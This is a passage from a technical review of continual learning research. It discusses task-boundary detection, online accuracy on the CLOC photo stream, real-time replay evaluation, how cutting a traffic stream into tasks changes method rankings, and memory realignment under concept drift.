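The two 2026 papers report different effects of boundaries on MVP, but the results don't conflict, because a boundary can help decide how much to train without helping decide which parameters to train. Yuan and colleagues used boundaries for how much to train, and LargeMonitor's boundaries raised MVP's anytime accuracy on CIFAR-100 without a buffer by 1.7 points. Yan and colleagues used them to choose which parameters to train, and replacing the true boundaries with a counter changed that accuracy by 0.01 points. The baselines are almost the same, 68.2% and 67.7%, so the settings are probably close enough to compare.

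The FlyPrompt test, which finds almost no benefit, is currently the stronger evidence because it is better controlled. It keeps the data, the number of experts and the updates per batch the same, and changes only where each expert starts. The LargeMonitor test changes the amount of training along with the timing.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes a task boundary, which can signal when to consolidate, from a task's identity, which can guide the learner's choice of behaviour. A boundary detector supplies only the boundary, so it can't identify which stored expert fits when an old task returns.

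Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, describe FiUni, a method for detecting boundaries when training language models. It summarises each batch by the main directions of its activations and gradients in the frozen pretrained model, then measures how much these overlap with the directions stored for earlier data. In their detection test, the method reused an existing module if the overlap was 0.85 or more, created a new one if it was below 0.65, and otherwise enlarged the closest module. It reuses or creates a module only after two consecutive batches give the same result.

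FiUni's decisions about when to switch modules often differ from the dataset boundaries. When the stream moved from Yelp reviews to Amazon reviews, it kept the same module, which is sensible because both tasks consist of rating reviews. On a stream of 15 text tasks with the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMA 3.1, FiUni averaged 76.0%, compared with 74.2% for the best method that used the true boundaries and 65.9% for training a single module throughout. With the smaller T5-Large, it averaged 68.3%, compared with 70.0% for a method that used the true boundaries. Han and colleagues didn't run FiUni with the true boundaries, so its lead with the larger model may come from how it builds its modules rather than where it switches them.

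Such a run would also require deciding which boundaries are the true ones. Korte and colleagues point out that the experimenter has to choose a criterion for every detector, and that different criteria give different boundaries in the same stream.

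## Time-ordered data and the effect of where tasks are cut

In almost all the streams described so far, an experimenter decided when each class would appear. Some datasets have timestamps, so their examples can be presented in chronological order instead. A stream ordered this way has no tasks until someone divides it. Researchers have trained on an undivided stream, and they have also divided one at several points to see how the results change.

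### CLOC: guessing where photographs were taken

CLOC, which Cai, Sener and Koltun built in 2021, contains about 39 million photographs in chronological order. The model has to predict which of 712 locations each photograph was taken in. Even on shuffled data, ordinary training reaches only 10 to 20% accuracy on held-out photographs, according to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024).

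The stream also serves as the test. The model predicts the location of each new photograph, then receives the answer and may train on it. If $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for image i, made before any training on that image, and $y_i$ is the correct location, online accuracy after n images is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\hat y_i = y_i].$$

Unlike anytime accuracy, this score isn't measured on all the classes seen so far, so a learner can score highly while remembering little, as long as the next image resembles the last few.

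In CLOC, consecutive photos often have the same location label. Suppose a photographer takes ten pictures in Rome and the stream shows them in a row. A program that always repeats the last correct answer gets nine of them right without using the images. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) tested a "blind" classifier that uses only patterns in the labels, and its online accuracy on large streams was unrealistically high. The paper also built a deep learner, OverAdapt, that exploits the same weakness and set a record for online accuracy.

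Cai and colleagues removed some of these short-term correlations in 2021, but many later papers, including the 2024 transformer paper, evaluate on the unfiltered stream. The transformer nearly doubled the previous best average accuracy, both with a frozen pretrained network and with one trained from scratch. It takes recent examples as part of its input, so some of the gain may come from correlated labels.

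The choice of score also changes which stored examples look most useful. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* compared sampling past images uniformly, sampling only the most recent ones, and mixing the two on CLOC. The mixture had the highest online accuracy, followed by recent images and then uniform sampling. Uniform sampling retained by far the most older information, and the mixture retained about half as much. Reservoir sampling is uniform, so it would look like a poor choice on online accuracy and the best choice on retention.

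### Replay when the stream does not wait

Online accuracy usually doesn't reflect how long training takes, because the stream in effect pauses until each method finishes its update. Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, removed the pause. If a method needs k times as much computation per update as the stream allows, it finishes one update every k steps. Meanwhile, an older version of the model makes the predictions, and the method never trains on the batches it missed.

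The speed of the stream is set so that plain ER just keeps up. At that speed, the other methods train on the following shares of the batches.

| Method | Computation relative to ER | Share of batches used for training |
|---|---|---|
| ER, ER-ACE | 1 | 100% |
| LwF | 1.33 | 75% |
| RWalk | 2 | 50% |
| MIR | 2.5 | 40% |
| PoLRS | 3 | 33% |
| GSS | 6 | 17% |

PoLRS, which Cai and colleagues proposed for CLOC, adapts the learning rate as the data change by training three copies of the model on every batch. GSS takes 6.5 times as much compute as ER, so rounding this to 6 gave GSS a slight advantage.

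ER beat every other method. Ghunaim and colleagues then slowed the stream so that each computationally heavy method could keep up, and gave ER the same amount of computation, which it used to replay more stored images per step. ER still did best, so the batches that slower methods missed can't fully explain its lead.

The result for ER-ACE is the most informative, because it uses the same amount of computation as ER. ER-ACE probably does worse here because it is weaker at learning new classes. Slow learning immediately lowers accuracy on the next photograph, while retention raises it only if an old pattern returns. The ER baseline also stores and replays recent images instead of the usual reservoir sample. That suits a stream with correlated labels, so ER's higher accuracy doesn't show that it retains more. ER still reached only about 20% accuracy, or 35% with the extra replay.

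More computation doesn't always help a continual learner. *CLA* (2025) compared methods that learn image features without labels, on CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, both split into tasks. With shuffled data, accuracy rose in proportion to the number of training passes, but on the continual stream it stopped rising beyond a certain number of passes per batch. At a low compute budget on CIFAR-100, ER with a reservoir did better than the paper's own method.

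*Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) limits only computation and lets the learner keep all past data. Its method stores features from a frozen pretrained network and classifies a new photograph by its nearest stored neighbours. Adding features to the store changes no weights, so it doesn't overwrite earlier learning. On CLOC this method did much better than the usual training methods, which did poorly even with access to all the old data.

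### One stream of network traffic, cut three ways

CLOC has no task boundaries, but many other experiments on time-ordered data cut the stream into tasks, usually by dividing it into equal periods. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (Filat, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the length of those periods matters.

Their stream holds 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider, limited to the 100 addresses with the densest data. A small transformer takes two days of measurements, including average connection duration, and predicts that duration for the next ten minutes. They cut the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives about 31, 9 or 6 tasks. Each length is a whole number of weeks plus two days, so with all three, each task starts two weekdays later than the one before. They use 80% of the samples in each task for training, 10% for validation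 and 10% for testing.

They trained the network with ER, EWC, LwF and plain fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000. Forgetting is how much the error on a task rises from its lowest earlier value to its final value. Backward transfer is how much the error on a task falls from when the network finished learning it to the end of the stream, so a positive value means later training helped.

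| Method | Error, 9 days | 30 days | 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | 30 days | 44 days | Backward transfer, 9 days | 30 days | 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 | 0.36 | 0.10 | −5.65 |
| ER | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 | 1.67 | 0.45 | −1.95 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
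| LwF | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

EWC has the highest error with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. ER has the best backward transfer with 9- and 30-day tasks, but with 44-day tasks it ranks third, and later training worsens its performance on earlier tasks. As tasks get longer, fine-tuning goes from almost no forgetting to by far the most. Someone who tested only 9- or 30-day tasks could conclude that this stream hardly needs protection against forgetting, whereas EWC and LwF look clearly useful with 44-day tasks.

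Some of these reversals involve very small differences. With 30-day tasks, all four errors lie within 0.36 of each other, and with 44-day tasks, EWC leads LwF by only 0.09. Filat and colleagues report how much each result varies between the three cuts, but not between repeated runs, so chance could explain the order of methods with similar errors. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap with 44-day tasks between EWC and LwF and the other two methods, which is more than three points.

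Where the tasks are cut also affects the errors through scaling, which has little to do with learning. Before training, the researchers divide the target by its largest value in the task's own training data. Suppose an address peaks at 100 in one period and at 200 in the next. If the two periods are separate tasks, a prediction that is off by 10 has a squared error of 0.01 in the first and 0.0025 in the second. If they form one task, the squared error is 0.0025 in both. The three columns of errors are therefore not in the same units, so comparing methods within a column is safer than comparing columns. The scaling doesn't explain the jump at 44 days, because it would tend to make errors smaller in longer tasks.

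Changing the cut also changed other parts of training. The network goes over each task repeatedly and stops early when the validation error no longer improves, so the number of updates can differ between cuts. Longer tasks also let the network revisit more of the stream before it moves on. Korte and colleagues predict that moving the boundaries shouldn't change the accuracy of a learner that ignores them. Fine-tuning has no special step at a boundary, yet its error changed. This result doesn't contradict the prediction, because the boundaries still determined which data the network could revisit and how the targets were scaled.

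### Measuring a cut before training

To detect such problems without training a network, Filat and colleagues describe each cut by how much the data change between tasks. Let $P_k$ be the distribution of the data in task k, and let d be the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which the values of one distribution must move to turn it into another.

The *plasticity profile* is the collection of distances between neighbouring tasks, $d(P_k, P_{k+1})$, and shows how often the learner faces mild or abrupt changes. The *stability profile* is the collection of distances between tasks further apart, $d(P_i, P_j)$, where $j - i$ is at least a chosen minimum. It shows how far later data differ from what the learner met earlier. Because both profiles are distributions, they can be compared between cuts with different numbers of tasks.

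Suppose traffic alternates every week between a level of 2 and a level of 6. With one-week tasks, the distance between neighbouring tasks is always 4, and tasks two weeks apart are identical. With two-week tasks, each task contains both levels in equal parts, so the distance between any two tasks is zero. The length of the tasks therefore determines whether the data shifts at every task boundary or at none.

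To compare two cuts, τ and σ, the researchers measure how far apart their plasticity profiles are ($D_{\text{pl}}$) and how far apart their stability profiles are ($D_{\text{st}}$), and combine the two:

$$D_{\text{prof}}(\tau,\sigma) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\text{pl}}^2 + \tfrac12 D_{\text{st}}^2}.$$

Boundary-Profile Sensitivity (BPS) is the average of this distance between a cut and copies of it in which each boundary moves at random by up to one day. A high value means the cut is fragile. These are the averages over the 100 addresses.

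| | 9 days | 30 days | 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Stability | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| BPS | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| BPS after shifting all boundaries by two days | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Short tasks appear the most fragile. This is partly by definition, because moving a boundary by one day affects a ninth of a 9-day task but only a forty-fourth of a 44-day one. The addresses also differ greatly, with standard deviations about as large as the averages.

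Filat and colleagues claim that these structural differences predict how much the results vary, but their own figures don't support this. The 30- and 44-day cuts have the most similar profiles (a distance of 0.75, against 0.85 for 9 and 30 days and 1.19 for 9 and 44), yet the average error of the four methods rises from 10.7 at 30 days to 28.8 at 44. The difference between 9 and 30 days is only about two. The 44-day cut also has the lowest BPS and the highest error, though a low BPS is meant to indicate only that small boundary shifts have little effect, not that the benchmark is easy. Testing whether such shifts have little effect on error would require training the four methods on the shifted boundaries, and the paper reports only the profiles for those.

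### A teacher that drifts along a smooth path

With real traffic, nobody knows the true rate of change. Korte and colleagues made a stream in which they controlled it. A small network, the teacher, assigns outputs to random inputs, and a larger one, the student, learns to reproduce them. The teacher's weights move gradually:

$$\Theta(t) = \Theta_0 + P\,w(t), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

Here $\Theta_0$ holds the 1,474 starting weights, $w(t)$ is a path through a space of a few dimensions, and the fixed random matrix $P$ converts that path into changes to all the weights.

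The researchers divided the stream into N tasks by stopping the teacher at N evenly spaced points on the path and drawing training examples at each. They used 5, 10 and 50 tasks, with 2,000, 1,000 and 200 examples per task. Each split had 10,000 examples in total, and the student went over each task ten times, so the number of gradient steps stayed the same. After the last task, they tested the student on every task.

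With a fine division, how well the student retained a task depended more on how similar it was to the last one. Neither division is better everywhere, because the student's errors with the fine division were higher than with the coarse one on dissimilar parts of the path and lower on similar parts, even when those came much earlier.

Running the 50 tasks in reverse order also reversed the pattern of errors along the path, and when the tasks ran in random order, position on the path no longer predicted the error. A longer path, with less similarity between its parts, raised the final error. In a further test that changed one part of the teacher at a time, the student forgot more when the teacher's output layer drifted than when its earlier layers did. This fits the earlier finding that much of the damage in image classifiers occurs in the last layer, although this student predicts two numbers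 instead of classes.

Changing the number of tasks in this experiment changes the training data as well as the position of the boundaries. With five tasks, the teacher makes four jumps, each a quarter of the path, and the student gets no examples from the functions in between. With 50, the teacher makes 49 small steps, so the two students train on different examples from the same path. The experiment is therefore closer to the comparison of abrupt and gradual transitions than to Filat and colleagues' experiment, where all the cuts used the same recording.

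The test is also very small. The student has two hidden layers of 128 units, trains with Adam, and has no buffer or other protection against forgetting. Replay might reduce the differences, since a reservoir would hold examples from the whole path. Korte and colleagues ran the student from five random starting points and left tests on standard benchmarks to future work.

### When stored examples go out of date

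Replay relies on old examples still being correct. On a Blurry-M stream they always are, because a stored picture of a frog comes from the same set as the frog pictures in the test. In the real world, the appearance of a class can change permanently, which is called concept drift. Replaying stored pictures then trains the network on how the class used to look.

Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026) proposed a remedy, Adaptive Memory Realignment (AMR), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*. It handles each returning class as follows.

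1. Run a fixed pretrained network on the stored images of the class and on the new ones, and measure how uncertain it is about each image, using the entropy of its predicted probabilities.
2. Compare the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 40% of the stored images but only 10% of the new ones have an entropy below 0.5, the gap is at least 0.3.
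3. If the gap is large enough to count as drift, delete all stored images of the class and fill their places with new, labelled ones.
4. Train on the current task and the updated buffer, then continue with reservoir sampling.

The argument for deleting old images rests on gradients. Let $G_{\text{old}}$ and $G_{\text{new}}$ be the average gradients for the old and new versions of a class, and let α be the share of its stored images that are up to date. Training on the new images and the buffer together then moves the weights along

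$$(1+\alpha)\,G_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{old}} .$$

Suppose the two gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.5. With no replacement, the combined direction has a cosine of 0.5 with $G_{\text{new}}$. Replacing half of the images raises this to 0.94 and replacing all of them raises it to 1, so most of the benefit in this example comes from the first half.

Reservoir sampling alone is slow to replace old images with changed ones. If four CIFAR-10 classes pass through the stream with 5,000 images each and then return with 5,000 changed images each, about half of the reservoir's images of these classes will still show the old version, whatever the value of K. The paper's own calculation is less convincing because it assumes that every new image enters the buffer and replaces a random one, as the "random" rule in the 2019 GSS experiments does. Under that assumption, with K = 500,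 5,000 new images would displace practically everything in the buffer.

Ashrafee and colleagues simulated drift by scrambling the images of all earlier classes, once or several times during the stream. They compared AMR with doing nothing about the drift and with "full relearning", which trains on all the changed images. The next table gives final accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with five tasks and drift at the second and fourth.

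| Method | K | No drift | Two drifts, no response | AMR | Full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 500 | 34.4 | 29.3 | 49.3 | 46.9 |
| ER | 5,000 | 66.2 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 63.2 |
| ER-ACE | 500 | 57.3 | 30.8 | 50.6 | 53.9 |
| ER-ACE | 5,000 | 68.8 | 32.4 | 65.3 | 61.3 |
| DER++ | 500 | 41.4 | 30.1 | 55.4 | 50.4 |
| DER++ | 5,000 | 65.2 | 35.3 | 64.2 | 64.1 |

Drift removes most of the benefit of a large buffer. Without drift, increasing K from 500 to 5,000 adds 31.8 points to ER. After two drifts, it adds only 6.8 points to ER and 1.6 to ER-ACE. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a network with a small buffer forgets the old versions sooner and so relies on them less. The large buffer still never does worse than the small one in this table.

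AMR recovers the loss with far fewer labels than full relearning. With K = 500 and a single drift, it needs 125 labelled images per class instead of 5,000. But doing nothing uses none of the changed images, so comparing AMR with it doesn't separate the benefit of adding new images from the benefit of deleting old ones. Giving the network the same new images while keeping the old ones would show whether deletion matters.

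With the small buffer, ER and DER++ score higher after drift and AMR than without drift, probably because the scrambling makes the test easier. The scrambling affects the earlier classes but not the latest ones, so a network trained on both scrambled and unscrambled images can separate the two groups by the scrambling alone.

AMR does not always help on harder data. On CIFAR-100 with K = 5,000 and four drifts, it raised ER from 11.0% to 24.1%. On TinyImageNet with K = 500, ER stayed at about 6% with or without AMR, and Strong Experience Replay, a variant with an added consistency loss, fell from 10.7% to 7.3% after two drifts. K = 500 leaves only two or three images per class, too few to describe the new version. Ashrafee and colleagues recommend K = 5,000 for large datasets.

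Deleting old examples also makes sense only if the old version of the data never returns. On MNIST-360, a digit at last round's angle is still a valid test image, and a model whose buffer kept only the latest angles would fail on it. A driving system that discarded its snow scenes in spring would likewise fail when snow returned.

### Natural and simulated change compared

The same paper also tests real change over time in photographs, using CLEAR-10, which has pictures of each class from 2004 to 2014. The network first learns from the earliest years, and when classes return, their pictures date from about 2012 to 2014. With K = 1,000, this shift lowered ER's final accuracy from 45.0% to 44.3%, whereas scrambling had lowered it by up to 30 points on CIFAR-10. AMR reached 51.5%, a gain of seven points. Because the drift had lowered accuracy by less than one point, most of that gain must come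 from something other than repairing the damage, probably the additional labelled photographs.

The change was also harder to detect. The uncertainty test that had worked on scrambled images found only about half of the shifts, so the researchers replaced it with a test that compares image features. A method tuned on simulated drift can therefore be suited to changes that are larger and easier to detect than natural ones.

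Simulated overlap has limitations too. Moving examples between tasks can't make a stored image obsolete. Images within a task are in random order, so a learner has no runs of related photographs to exploit. The experimenter can also feed the stream to the network at any convenient speed, which hides the effect of slow updates unless the experimenter fixes the rate at which data arrive, as Ghunaim and colleagues did.

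Simulated streams give researchers more control than CLOC, which exists in only one version. For example, raising M from 0 to 30 with the same images and buffer isolates the effect of overlap. Korte and colleagues note in their review of benchmarks that CLOC does not specify how similar its different periods are or how fast it changes. They found no benchmark that varies the rate of change on the same stream while keeping the manner of presentation fixed. One way to build such a benchmark would be to apply the half-normal shuffle to CLOC with several values of σ. Small values would break up the runs of related photographs but leave the slow changes intact, while large values would gradually remove the slow changes too.
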